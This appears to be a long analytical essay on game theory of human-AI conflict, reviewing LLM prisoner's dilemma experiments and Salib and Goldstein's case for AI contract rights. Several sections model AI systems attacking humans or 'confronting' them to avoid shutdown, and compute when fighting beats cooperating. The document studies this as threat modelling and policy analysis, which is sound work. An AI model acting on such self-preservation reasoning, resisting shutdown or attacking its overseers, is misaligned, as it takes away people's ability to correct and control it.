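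*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) used simulated players instead of people. The "AI" players learned by trial and error to maximise their average reward. The "humans" followed prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than twice as strongly as equal gains. Some "humans" learned from experience, while others knew the payoffs and ignored the history of play. In each run, two players made 50,000 moves and remembered either nothing or the previous two rounds.

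In the prisoner's dilemma, all but two of the pairings settled on mutual defection. In one, a learning "human" that compared its payoff with its opponent's kept cooperating about 10% of the time, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The other was between two learning "humans" with memory.

Theory predicts mutual defection for players without memory. Mutual defection is more interesting among learners that could remember two rounds, because they had a cooperative equilibrium available and mostly failed to find it. Tit-for-tat requires remembering only one round, and players who care about their long-run average payoff are patient enough to sustain it. Waldner and colleagues say they aren't trying to predict how people and AI systems behave, and their study included no people or language models.

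*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with people, in which 195 participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Half of the design used GPT-4 as it was, and the other half used GPT-4 prompted to predict the participant's move before choosing its own. The prediction prompt led to mutual cooperation slightly more often, but it made no detectable difference to participants' scores. It also made participants more likely to believe that they were playing against a human.

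In a large online experiment with two-player economic games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less cooperative, less trusting and less trustworthy when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions.

### Language models against each other

Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play against Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, two older OpenAI models and some simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, much as grim trigger would play. Failure to understand the program doesn't explain this, because when the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds, the best reply to an opponent that cooperates regardless. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

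Permanent defection is the equilibrium outcome when players know that there are ten rounds, but GPT-4 doesn't seem to have reached this outcome by backward induction. In further tests, GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round.

Other models of that period were more forgiving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of three models against opponents with different rates of defection. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did, and rarely retaliated against an opponent that seldom defected.

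The clearest test of the discount condition comes from Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told each model how likely the match was to end after each round. Two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and ten classic strategies made up a population of 24, and all of them played one another. The more successful strategies then gained copies, and the process went through five phases. The chance of another round was above the 0.5 threshold in two tournaments and below it in a third:

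| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed where theory predicts it should, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than it had before. By the third phase of the last tournament, GPT-4o-mini had died out. By the fifth, the population was 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat.

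The scores behind the extinction were close. Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move and GPT-4o-mini 2.171. Payne and Alloui-Cros squared each strategy's relative score when calculating its number of copies, then rounded to whole copies, so small differences in score could have large effects. They also ran each of these tournaments only once.

The models explained each move in writing, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue from nearly 32,000 of these explanations that reasoning about the opponent and the time horizon shaped the models' choices. The reasoning was not always good. In one example, each round had a 25% chance of being the last, and Gemini cited this as a reason to defect against generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection 10% of the time. Assuming Gemini had defected in the previous round, returning to steady cooperation would have earned it about 9.3 points on average over the rest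 of the match, compared with 5.6 for continuing to defect.

When Payne and Alloui-Cros put Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku together with only two simple programs, and a 90% chance of another round, all three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. This high rate of cooperation depended on which other players took part.

Newer models haven't converged on one way of playing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the two moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of rounds, sometimes even after its opponent had defected, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.8%, typically by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. That is the best reply to grim trigger when the last round is known, but it takes only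 the first step of backward induction, which would lead to defection in every round if carried through. Models from the same company tended to cooperate at similar rates.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a second study of recent models, covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. It reported a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The two studies are compatible, since many models can lean towards cooperation while a few hardly cooperate at all. Together, they rule out any simple claim that language models as a class are cooperative or ruthless.

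### Points and real stakes

These experiments can show whether a model detects an opponent's strategy, accounts for the chance of another round, retaliates or forgives. They can also show that models with similar abilities behave very differently. But GPT-4o-mini almost always cooperated even in a tournament where defecting was the better strategy, so its cooperation in the other tournaments probably wasn't a calculated response to the threat of punishment.

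It is much harder to infer what an AI system would do to protect a goal of its own. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models the goal of maximising their total score. Losing points didn't lead to shutdown or retraining, and winning them gave the models no resources to use elsewhere. A system that cooperates for points might still resist if cooperation meant giving up its own goal, and one that defects in a matrix game might be following the instruction to score highly rather than pursuing a hostile aim. Stakes were also low for the human players, whom Akata and colleagues paid one cent a point, up to a bonus of £2.

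The models' training data probably also included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Neutral labels remove the game's familiar wording, but a model can still recognise it from the payoffs. A real dispute over computing power or control of a system wouldn't come with a payoff table, and the two sides might disagree about whether shutting down a server was a defection. Players using grim trigger or tit-for-tat need to know what counts as defection before they can punish it.

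The experiments also keep the two players equal. Both start every round with the same moves and payoffs, however often one has exploited the other. In a conflict over resources, a successful defection could leave the victim less able to retaliate, so that R − P, what the defector loses each round once cooperation ends, shrinks as the defector grows stronger. If P rises from 1 to 2 for the stronger side while its other payoffs stay the same, the discount factor it needs for cooperation rises from 0.5 to ⅔. At a δ of 0.6, grim trigger would deter the stronger side from defecting before the change but not after it.

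## Legal rights and trade as ways to change the equilibrium

In the state of nature game, AI systems fight partly because the law lets their owners shut them down at will. Salib and Goldstein compare two ways a legislature could change that. It could protect AI systems against the worst things people could do to them, or it could let them make contracts, own property and sue. Salib and Goldstein reject the first as a safety measure on its own and recommend the second.

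### Basic protections

The first package of rights might protect an AI system from deletion and from having its goals changed without its consent. Its owners could still make it work for them all the time. In the model, humans choose whether to exploit or ignore AI systems, and AI systems choose whether to obey or attack.

| Basic protections | AI systems obey | AI systems attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
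| Humans ignore | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000★ |
| Humans exploit | 3,500★, 1,500★ | 1,000★, 1,000 |

Only the lower-left payoffs differ from the state of nature, where humans would get 5,000 and a passive AI system would get 0. The protections move 1,500 from humans to AI systems. That is enough to make AI systems obey, because fighting back would get them only 1,000. Exploitation is still the dominant strategy for humans.

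This equilibrium is strict, since either side would lose 500 by switching alone. It is also Pareto-optimal, because every other outcome gives humans less than 3,500. For the same reason, no joint change would benefit both sides, so the equilibrium is strong in Aumann's sense. Mutual attack in the original game is also strict, but it is neither Pareto-optimal nor strong.

Humans get 70% of the total in this equilibrium. Both sides would gain if an AI system bought its freedom for 1,000, which would leave humans with 4,000 and the system with 2,000. But the system owns nothing to pay with, and once humans left it alone, it would do better by attacking.

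Human safety therefore depends on continued exploitation. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans who became more altruistic towards AI systems would be less safe. Suppose humans value each point an AI system gets at w points of their own. Against an obedient system, exploiting is worth 3,500 + 1,500w and ignoring is worth 3,000 + 3,000w, so ignoring is better if w is above one third. Ignoring is then also better against a system that attacks, so humans leave AI systems alone, AI systems attack, and humans end up with 0 points. Kind humans would do better to strengthen the protections, up to a limit, while continuing to exploit.

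### How large the transfer can be

Let T be what humans get by attacking a passive AI system, and let t be the amount that the protections transfer. Humans then get T − t from exploiting an obedient system, and the system gets t. Two conditions have to hold:

- AI systems must prefer obeying to fighting, so t > 1,000.
- Humans must prefer exploiting to ignoring, so T − t > 3,000.

Together, these conditions require 1,000 < t < T − 3,000, which is possible only if T is above 4,000. When T is 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. Salib and Goldstein also consider a T of 3,999, which would correspond to attacks that did somewhat more damage. The conflict is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the transfer would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, so no set of basic protections gives it a peaceful equilibrium in pure strategies.

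The second condition means that the arrangement fails if humans gain too little from exploitation. Humans would then rather leave an obedient system alone, and a system that humans leave alone attacks.

Salib and Goldstein take this as evidence that basic protections are fragile. That is fair, but the failure is more gradual than their example suggests. With T at 3,999 and a transfer of 1,001, exploiting an obedient system pays humans 2,998, only 2 less than ignoring it. The game has one equilibrium, and it is mixed. AI systems attack with the probability *a* that makes humans indifferent:

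2,998(1 − *a*) + 1,000*a* = 3,000(1 − *a*), so *a* = 2/1,002, or about 0.2%.

Without the protections, both sides would certainly attack. If T falls to 3,500 and the transfer stays the same, the chance of an AI attack rises to about a third. Protections can therefore reduce the danger even where they can't remove it. But a mixed equilibrium is always weak, and players who learn from noisy experience tend to drift away from one, so a calculated risk of 0.2% isn't very reassuring.

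### Promises that humans can take back

Even when T is 5,000, the arrangement has a credibility problem, because once an AI system has decided to obey, humans get 5,000 by revoking its protections and attacking, but only 3,500 by respecting them. If the system expects that, it will attack first, and humans who foresee this will attack too.

A little doubt need not have this effect. Suppose the AI system thinks that humans will revoke its protections with probability r. Obeying is then worth 1,500(1 − r), because the system gets 0 if it is caught off guard. Attacking is worth 1,000 either way, so the system obeys as long as r is below one third. If the transfer were 1,900, the system would obey as long as r was below 47%, but humans would gain 1,900 rather than 1,500 by revoking the protections. Salib and Goldstein stress this second effect, that AI systems have less reason to believe a promise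 when humans must give up more to keep it.

A different kind of right might make the promise more credible. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish corporate persons, which the state creates and may dissolve at its discretion, from natural persons, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke. Salib and Goldstein recommend rights of the corporate kind. Alexander and Simon suggest that when survival is at stake, only the rights of natural persons may reliably produce a cooperative equilibrium. (They don't think current AI systems qualify as natural persons, and they don't advocate building systems that would.) However, calling a right irrevocable doesn't reduce what humans gain by violating it, so it makes a violation less likely only if judges, officials and soldiers would refuse to take part.

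Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, all critics of AI rights, fear that such rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that a kill-switch destroys a system, while an off-switch stores its weights and current state so that somebody can restart it later. They argue that American law could require an off-switch even for AI systems with the rights of natural persons, much as it allows quarantine and pre-trial detention for people.

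In the state of nature game, a reversible shutdown could have the same effect as the transfer. Suppose an AI system expects to be restarted after a suspension with probability q, and a restart is worth 3,000 to it. Accepting suspension is then worth 3,000q, which exceeds the 1,000 from fighting if q is above one third. The system would still have to trust the people who held its stored copy.

### Trade that courts can enforce

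Basic protections make AI systems better off at human expense. Trade can make both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein begin with a simple sale. Without a way to enforce agreements, each party does best by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing in return:

| Sale without an enforceable contract | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5★ |
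| Buyer keeps the money | 5★, 0 | 1★, 1★ |

This "goods game" is a prisoner's dilemma without violence. The seller keeps the goods, the buyer keeps the money, and each gets 1 where a completed sale would have given each of them 3. A court changes the payoffs by making whoever breaks the agreement compensate the other:

| Sale with an enforceable contract | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
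| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer pays | 3★, 3★ | 2★, 2 |
| Buyer keeps the money | 2, 2★ | 1, 1 |

A one-sided breach now gives each party 2. The total falls from 5 to 4 because the lawsuit uses up 1. Keeping the agreement is the dominant strategy for both, so in equilibrium nobody breaks it or pays for a lawsuit.

This can work even if courts are imperfect. If a victim gets compensation with probability e, breaking the agreement is worth 5(1 − e) + 2e = 5 − 3e on average. That is less than 3 if e is above two thirds.

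In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Filan objected that suing over a small deal often costs more than the sum in dispute, and that people mostly keep their word to protect their reputations. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but argued that it works best in small communities where the same people deal with one another repeatedly, and that large economies of strangers also need law. He added that under present law, a company could take all the coins in an AI system's digital wallet, because they would already belong to the company.

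A contract not to attack wouldn't change the payoffs in this way. A court can lower the payoff from breaking a sales contract from 5 to 2, but a successful attack might leave no court to rule on it, in which case the attacker would keep its 5,000.

Ordinary deals don't have this problem. An AI system could promise a new vaccine in return for computing time, and if the owner of the computers refused access, a court could order the owner to provide it. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems would also need property rights and the right to sue people who harmed them to make contracts worthwhile. Otherwise, owners or governments could take whatever a system earned, and buyers could threaten to destroy the system instead of paying it.

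These rights would also make penalties more useful, because a system with money and trading partners can lose some of its money or some of its partners. The law could then punish small violations with small penalties.

### Testing the 1,667 rounds

In the contract-rights model, the two sides decide in every round whether to trade or attack. If one side attacks while the other is trading, the game ends with a total of 5,000 for the attacker and 0 for the victim. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single sale is worth only 3, but trade can continue indefinitely, while a successful attack happens only once.

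Each completed trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001, which Salib and Goldstein conclude is more than it could have got by attacking. In the interview, Salib described the two sides as choosing between war and trade every day. At that rate, 1,667 rounds would take a little over four and a half years. The resulting game is a stag hunt, in which lasting trade and mutual attack are both strict equilibria.

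The calculation gives a payoff in round 1,667 the same weight as a payoff today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the players are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

| Discount factor per round | Value of endless trade | Rounds needed to exceed 5,000 |
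| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |

Whether 0.9994 is a demanding threshold depends on how long a round lasts. If the two sides trade daily, it corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, which many people and companies exceed. If they trade monthly, it corresponds to more than 0.99 a year, which few exceed. The choice between trade and attack depends on how the spoils of an attack compare with a year's gains from trade. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a steady stream of gains is worth about 20 times one year's gains, so trade is better as long as an attack would yield less than that.

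The discount factor also reflects the chance that trade will stop. A perfectly patient player does better by trading only if it expects more than about 1,667 further rounds. An AI system that traded daily but expected a newer model to replace it within a year would expect to earn only about 1,100 from trade. Contract rights would do little to restrain that system unless it also had some assurance that it would continue to exist.

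*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) states a similar condition for a game in which humans either trust an advanced AI system or strike first. Let Δ be the system's payoff from confrontation minus its payoff without it. Peace is an equilibrium if Δ is negative. The paper concludes that conflict is otherwise the only equilibrium, but if Δ is exactly zero, peace should still be a weak equilibrium, because a trusted system would be indifferent between cooperating and fighting. In the contract-rights model, Δ is 5,000 − 3/(1 − δ), which is −1,000 when δ is 0.9995 and +2,000 when δ is 0.999. A small change in δ, which reflects how long the AI system expects trade to last, can therefore determine whether it prefers peace.

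Two things could make the threshold less demanding. The gains from trade might grow. If they grew by a share g each round, endless trade would be worth

3/(1 − δ(1 + g)),

as long as δ(1 + g) is below 1. With δ at 0.999 and growth of 0.05% a round, that is nearly 6,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides astronomically rich. With any discounting, they need growth of this kind to get that result, because a constant gain of 3 a round has a limited value.

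The model also understates the payoff from peace. In the state of nature game, two sides that leave each other alone get 3,000 each from their own resources, but the contract-rights model counts only what they earn by trading. If they keep the 3,000, trade has to add only 2,000. Each sale adds 2, assuming that the 1 each party would have had without the sale is already part of the 3,000. Trade then overtakes attack after 1,001 rounds, and the discount factor has to be above 0.999 instead of 0.9994.

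### Past gains and the last round

In the contract-rights model, an attacker's total is fixed at 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned. A side that trades for 1,000 rounds and then attacks therefore forfeits its past gains and ends up with 5,000 rather than 8,000.

The three-round example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix depends on the assumption that attackers do not keep their past gains. Each round of honoured contracts earns each side 4, and attacking a peaceful partner gives a total of 10, including any earlier earnings. In the last round, a player that has already earned 8 gets 12 by trading again and 10 by attacking, so it trades. If attackers kept their past gains, attacking in that round would give it 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first.

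Forfeiture is plausible for wealth that a war would destroy, such as data centres, but less plausible for benefits that a side has already enjoyed, such as a cure that a patient has received. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a misaligned system that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it lost a data centre, the primes it had already found would still count towards its goal.

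The second assumption, that nobody foresees a final round, matters only if attackers keep their gains from earlier rounds. Salib and Goldstein write that the cooperative equilibrium exists only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, yet their three-round example has a known end and a cooperative equilibrium. If attackers forfeit their earlier gains, players can still cooperate when the end is known, as long as it comes late enough. In a game of exactly 2,000 rounds, a player that trades to the end gets 6,000, and one that attacks at any point gets 5,000. Without forfeiture, trading in the last round earns 3 and attacking earns 5,000, so each player expects an attack in that round and has reason to attack in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

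If attackers keep what they have earned and there is no known final round, a player compares the extra 5,000 from attacking now with the value of all future trade, as in the table of discount factors. Players face the same comparison in every round, so a thousand rounds of peaceful trade don't make an attack any less attractive.

Savings could make attacking more attractive. Suppose both sides save everything they earn and an attacker also captures the victim's savings. After k rounds, an attack brings in 5,000 + 3k. With δ at 0.9999, future trade is always worth 30,000, so attacking becomes better after about 8,300 rounds, or 23 years of daily trade. Both sides can work out that date at the start, so it has the same effect as a known last round, and trade unravels backward from it. Trade could last in this version only if the two sides consumed most of what they earned, war destroyed most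 of the savings, or the gains from trade kept growing.

### Evidence that trade reduces violence

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with research on conflicts between people:

- A study by Saumitra Jha compared Indian cities. Those with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today.
- Jha and Moses Shayo ran a randomised trial that gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. Those participants voted for peace more often than the others.
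- In a 1999 review of research on trade and conflict, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.

The trial gives the best evidence that exposure to trade changes people's behaviour, because it chose at random who got to trade. But it measured votes, not violence, and buying shares on a market is different from depending on an enemy for goods. The Indian comparison suggests that trade can have lasting effects on violence, though cities where the two groups once traded may also have differed in other ways that kept the peace. In the review, most studies that found a link between trade and conflict among nations found that more trade went with less conflict, but about a third found the opposite. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since countries that expect peace have more reason to trade.

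This evidence makes it reasonable to think that trade gives people a reason to avoid violence. It is much less informative about the case in the model, where one successful attack ends the relationship for good and the winner takes everything left. Riots and most wars leave both groups in existence, so the victims can retaliate or stop trading. The studies also can't show how large the gains from trade have to be, which the 1,667 rounds are meant to measure.

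### Could humans confiscate AI wealth?

Humans would still write the laws, so if AI systems grew rich through trade, a future government could tax away or seize their wealth. AI systems that expected this would have less reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein raise this problem when they ask whether AI systems would also need political rights to protect their property.

They answer that many people and companies have secure property without political rights. Non-citizens can't vote in many elections, and foreign companies operating abroad lack free speech rights in the United States, yet few governments tax either group so heavily that its property becomes worthless. A government that did so would lose the benefits of doing business with that group.

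The loss of future trade is a good reason for a government not to confiscate everything early on, but it gets weaker as AI systems' savings grow. Suppose that AI systems save all their earnings and would never trade again after a confiscation. After k rounds, humans could seize 3k but would lose future trade worth about 3/(1 − δ). They would gain more than they lose once k is above 1/(1 − δ), which is 2,000 rounds if δ is 0.9995. If AI systems saved only a quarter of their earnings, it would take 8,000 rounds.

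With δ at 0.9999, humans could also tax away almost five-sixths of an AI system's gains from trade without giving it a reason to stop trading and attack. An AI system that keeps 0.5 of the 3 it earns in each round still expects 5,000 in total, as much as it would get by attacking. The incentive that Salib and Goldstein describe protects AI systems from total confiscation, but it permits an arrangement nearly as unequal as the folk theorem allows.

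A case in one of their footnotes shows another weakness. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich Jewish merchants and used them to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal. According to the historian Pieter Emmer, whom they quote, the king and the nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition. It kept the money, while others bore most of the loss of trade. A finance ministry short of cash, or a company that wanted to seize its own AI system's earnings, might be in a similar position.

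*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger form of ownership, in which AI systems would own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. These property rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. They would protect a system's existence better than they would protect its savings, and a legislature might still repeal them. An AI system that doubted human promises could protect itself more simply by spending its earnings as they came in, for example on computing time used at once. Humans would then have little to seize, but a court would also have little to take as a penalty.

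## How one of two equilibria is reached in the long run

Contract rights turn the conflict between humans and AI systems into a stag hunt. Lasting trade is a strict equilibrium if it is worth more than 5,000 to each side, but mutual attack remains one too. In the table, V is what each side earns in total if both keep trading:

| With contract rights | AI systems trade | AI systems attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
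| Humans trade | V★, V★ | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000★, 1,000★ |

### How much trust trade requires

Game theorists compare such equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more in it than in any other equilibrium, which is always true of trade here. Risk dominance also depends on what a player loses by guessing wrong about the other. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy earns more on average when the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy.

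Suppose that one side thinks the other will trade with probability q. Trading is worth qV, because a trader gets nothing if the other side attacks. Attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is therefore better only if

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Rounds of trade, without discounting | V | Trade is better if the other side's chance of trading is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
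| 1,750 | 5,250 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.8% |

Trade is risk-dominant only if V is above 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds. After 1,667 rounds, trade is just barely an equilibrium, and a side that sees even a 1% chance of attack does better by attacking first. With discounting, 3/(1 − δ) must exceed 6,000, so δ must be above 0.9995 per round. (If both sides also keep the 3,000 that they have in peacetime and each trade adds 2, then 1,500 rounds are enough.)

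Salib and Goldstein argue that payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour cooperation, because its payoffs are far higher than those of conflict. Both criteria do favour cooperation when V is large, but their condition for a cooperative equilibrium is only that V exceeds 5,000, and the criteria disagree when V is between 5,000 and 6,000. The experiments Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed suggest that risk matters in such cases, since cooperation became common only when it was fairly safe.

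The two sides may also value trade differently. Harsanyi and Selten's general definition compares the products of the players' losses from leaving each equilibrium when the other side does not. Trade is then risk-dominant if (humans' V − 5,000) × (AI systems' V − 5,000) is more than 1,000 × 1,000. If trade is worth 5,200 to humans and 12,000 to AI systems, the product is 1.4 million, so trade is risk-dominant. But humans still need to be 83% sure that AI systems will trade for trading to be their better choice, while AI systems need to be only 12.5% sure that humans will.

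### A tie in the three-round example

In the three-round example from Salib and Goldstein's appendix, each side gets 12 if both cooperate throughout. If one side attacks while the other cooperates, the attacker gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. A side can also break the current contract without attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that cooperation is the only risk-dominant equilibrium of the first round.

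With these payoffs, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate, attacking is worth (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and cooperating is worth (0 + 12)/2 = 6. Attacking and cooperating also tie if the other side is equally likely to attack, cooperate or break the contract. Both are worth 10 against a side that breaks it, so both average 22/3. The same tie recurs in the last round after two rounds of cooperation.

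Adding a fourth round would fix the example. Full cooperation would then be worth 16, so a 50% chance of it would be worth 8, which is more than the 6 from attacking. The error doesn't affect the claim that cooperation is an equilibrium.

### Law as a focal point

When a game has several equilibria, players may settle on the one they expect others to notice and choose, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. A rule to drive on the right works largely this way, since nobody wants to be the only driver on the left. Salib and Goldstein think AI rights could similarly make peace a focal point, and they cite legal scholars who regard this kind of coordination as law's main function.

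The argument is a reply to two kinds of sceptic. Realists in international relations hold that states obey international law only when it suits them, and one could say the same of humans facing powerful AI systems. Robert Ellickson, a legal scholar, found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes by informal norms, with little help from law. An extreme version of his view implies that people will grant AI systems rights without any legal reform, because trade is so valuable.

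Salib and Goldstein answer that law coordinates the many people who act for humanity. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract contrary to the written law, even if doing so would be wise. A company is unlikely to give an obsolete, badly aligned system its own bank account unless the law requires it to. Informal norms, like reputation, work best in small communities.

Even if legislation couldn't change anybody's payoffs, AI systems might learn from it that humans gain more from trade than from war, and that humans know this and intend to act on it. Repeated small contracts could then build further trust, much as arms control agreements rely on repeated exchanges of information.

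How much information is needed depends on V. If V is 30,000, a law only has to persuade AI systems that humans are more than 4% likely to keep trading. If V is 5,250, it has to persuade each side that the other is more than 80% likely to keep trading. A statute that binds courts can assure AI systems about humans more easily than it can assure humans about AI systems, because it doesn't show what an AI system will do.

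### Granting rights early

Salib and Goldstein say that legislators should grant these rights, at the latest, by the time the first AI system has a real chance of resisting human control. They would prefer that legislators act earlier, once AI systems can use the rights to their own benefit. (A right to make binding agreements can harm someone who makes foolish ones, which is also why most US states let children cancel their contracts.) In effect, humans would make their cooperative move before AI systems could make any move.

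They expect AI systems to believe this move because it would require a sacrifice from humans, who can force a low-power system to work entirely for them but would have to share the gains under a contract. Economists would call a promise that required no sacrifice "cheap talk".

But the cost has to be high enough that a government planning to attack later would not pay it. Suppose that without the grant, both sides would attack and get 1,000 each. A government that grants rights, waits for AI systems to rely on them and then attacks gets 5,000, a gain of 4,000. It will therefore imitate an honest government if the rights cost less than 4,000. An honest government gains V − 1,000 from a lasting peace and will pay anything less than that. The grant reveals a government's intentions only if its cost c satisfies

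4,000 < c < V − 1,000.

If V is 6,000, the cost has to be between 4,000 and 5,000. Sharing the income of a few weak systems might cost much less. Salib and Goldstein note that trading with such systems might be more profitable than dominating them, in which case the grant would cost nothing. They argue that the grant would still reveal what humans gain from cooperation. But it would reveal only what humans gain from cooperating with weak systems, and a government could welcome that trade and still intend to attack strong ones.

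Trade during the period of weakness also doesn't show whether an AI system plans to attack later, because a system that can't yet attack will trade either way.

Salib and Goldstein's answer to another objection weakens the signal further. To critics who might worry that early rights would be impossible to take back, they respond that people would unite and override the rights after a frightening incident, such as a failed AI takeover. If so, an AI system can expect to lose its rights because of what another system did. They also say that AI systems with rights would become part of everyday life, which could make humans reluctant to get rid of them. They present this as a danger of acting too early, but it may be the best way for early rights to keep the peace. Companies, customers and courts that depended on trade with AI systems would lose if humans attacked those systems, which would lower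 the 5,000 payoff that makes an attack tempting.

### When an AI system fears shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a paper from January 2026, derives an AI system's incentive to fight from its fear of shutdown. The system earns a reward r in each time step while it runs. In each step, humans shut it down with probability p. It can instead "confront" them, which costs it C and that step's reward but always succeeds and makes it safe for good. With a discount factor of δ, the two policies are worth

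r/(1 − δ(1 − p)) for cooperating, and −C + δr/(1 − δ) for confronting.

The incentive to confront, Δ, is the value of confronting minus the value of cooperating. If r is 1, δ is 0.99 and p, the chance of shutdown at each step, is 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C. The system therefore confronts humans if C, the cost of confronting, is below 48.75. With δ at 0.9 and p at 10%, it does so only if C is below about 3.74. With δ at 0.5, it never does, even if p is 50%.

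Guaranteed success is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, that failure ends in shutdown, and that the system loses C either way. If δ is 0.99, p is 1% and C is 10, the system prefers to cooperate unless its chance of success is above about 61%.

Humans then choose whether to trust the system or strike first, while the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Humans most prefer to trust a system that cooperates, then to strike and shut down one that cooperates, then to strike one that fights, and least of all to trust one that fights. The system gets a payoff of 0 if it cooperates and humans strike.

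The paper's theorem that conflict is inevitable unless Δ is negative fails in more than the case where Δ is exactly zero. The proof treats a first strike as the humans' dominant strategy when Δ isn't negative, but humans still do better by trusting a system that cooperates. It also leaves open whether a system gains or loses by fighting back against a strike. The result depends on that payoff:

| | Fighting back is worth more than 0 | Fighting back is worth less than 0 |
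| --- | --- | --- |
| Δ above 0 | Conflict is the only equilibrium | No equilibrium without randomising |
| Δ below 0 | Peace and conflict are both equilibria | Peace is the only equilibrium |

In the upper-right case, the best responses form a cycle. The system fights if humans trust it, humans strike if it fights, it gives in if they strike, and they trust it if it gives in. Suppose the system gets −10 by fighting back and its other payoffs are the same as in the example where C is 10. Suppose also that the four outcomes are worth 10, 4, 2 and 0 to humans, from best to worst. In the mixed equilibrium, the system then fights with probability 75% and humans trust it with probability 21%. Peace is unlikely, at about 5%, but conflict isn't inevitable.

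The lower-left case is a stag hunt, in which a system that would rather not start a war may still end up in one because each side expects the other to attack. According to the paper, humans who suspect a harmless system may strike it first.

A deeper problem is that p stays the same when humans decide to trust the system. If trust means never shutting it down, p is 0 and Δ becomes −(C + r), which is negative unless confronting somehow benefits the system at once. Peace is then always an equilibrium, even with a misaligned system. (In this model a takeover brings only safety, whereas an attacker in the state of nature also gains resources.)

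The theorem's warning makes more sense if p covers shutdowns that the people who trust the system can't prevent, such as a decision by a later government or a new owner. With δ at 0.99 and C at 10, the system prefers peace only if that risk is below about one in 800 per step. Legal protection against shutdown could therefore help by lowering p, even if it didn't increase what the system would lose by fighting.

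### Adaptation and basins of attraction

Players may also reach an equilibrium by trial and error. The replicator dynamics describe a large population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If x is the share who trade, random pairing with the payoffs of the stag hunt gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(V − 4,000)x − 1,000].

The expression in square brackets is the payoff from trading minus the payoff from attacking. It is zero when x is 1,000/(V − 4,000), which is also the required level of trust. If more than this share trade at the start, trade spreads to everyone, and if fewer do, it dies out. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are its basin of attraction. In this game, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. When V is 10,000, trade spreads to everyone from any starting share above one sixth.

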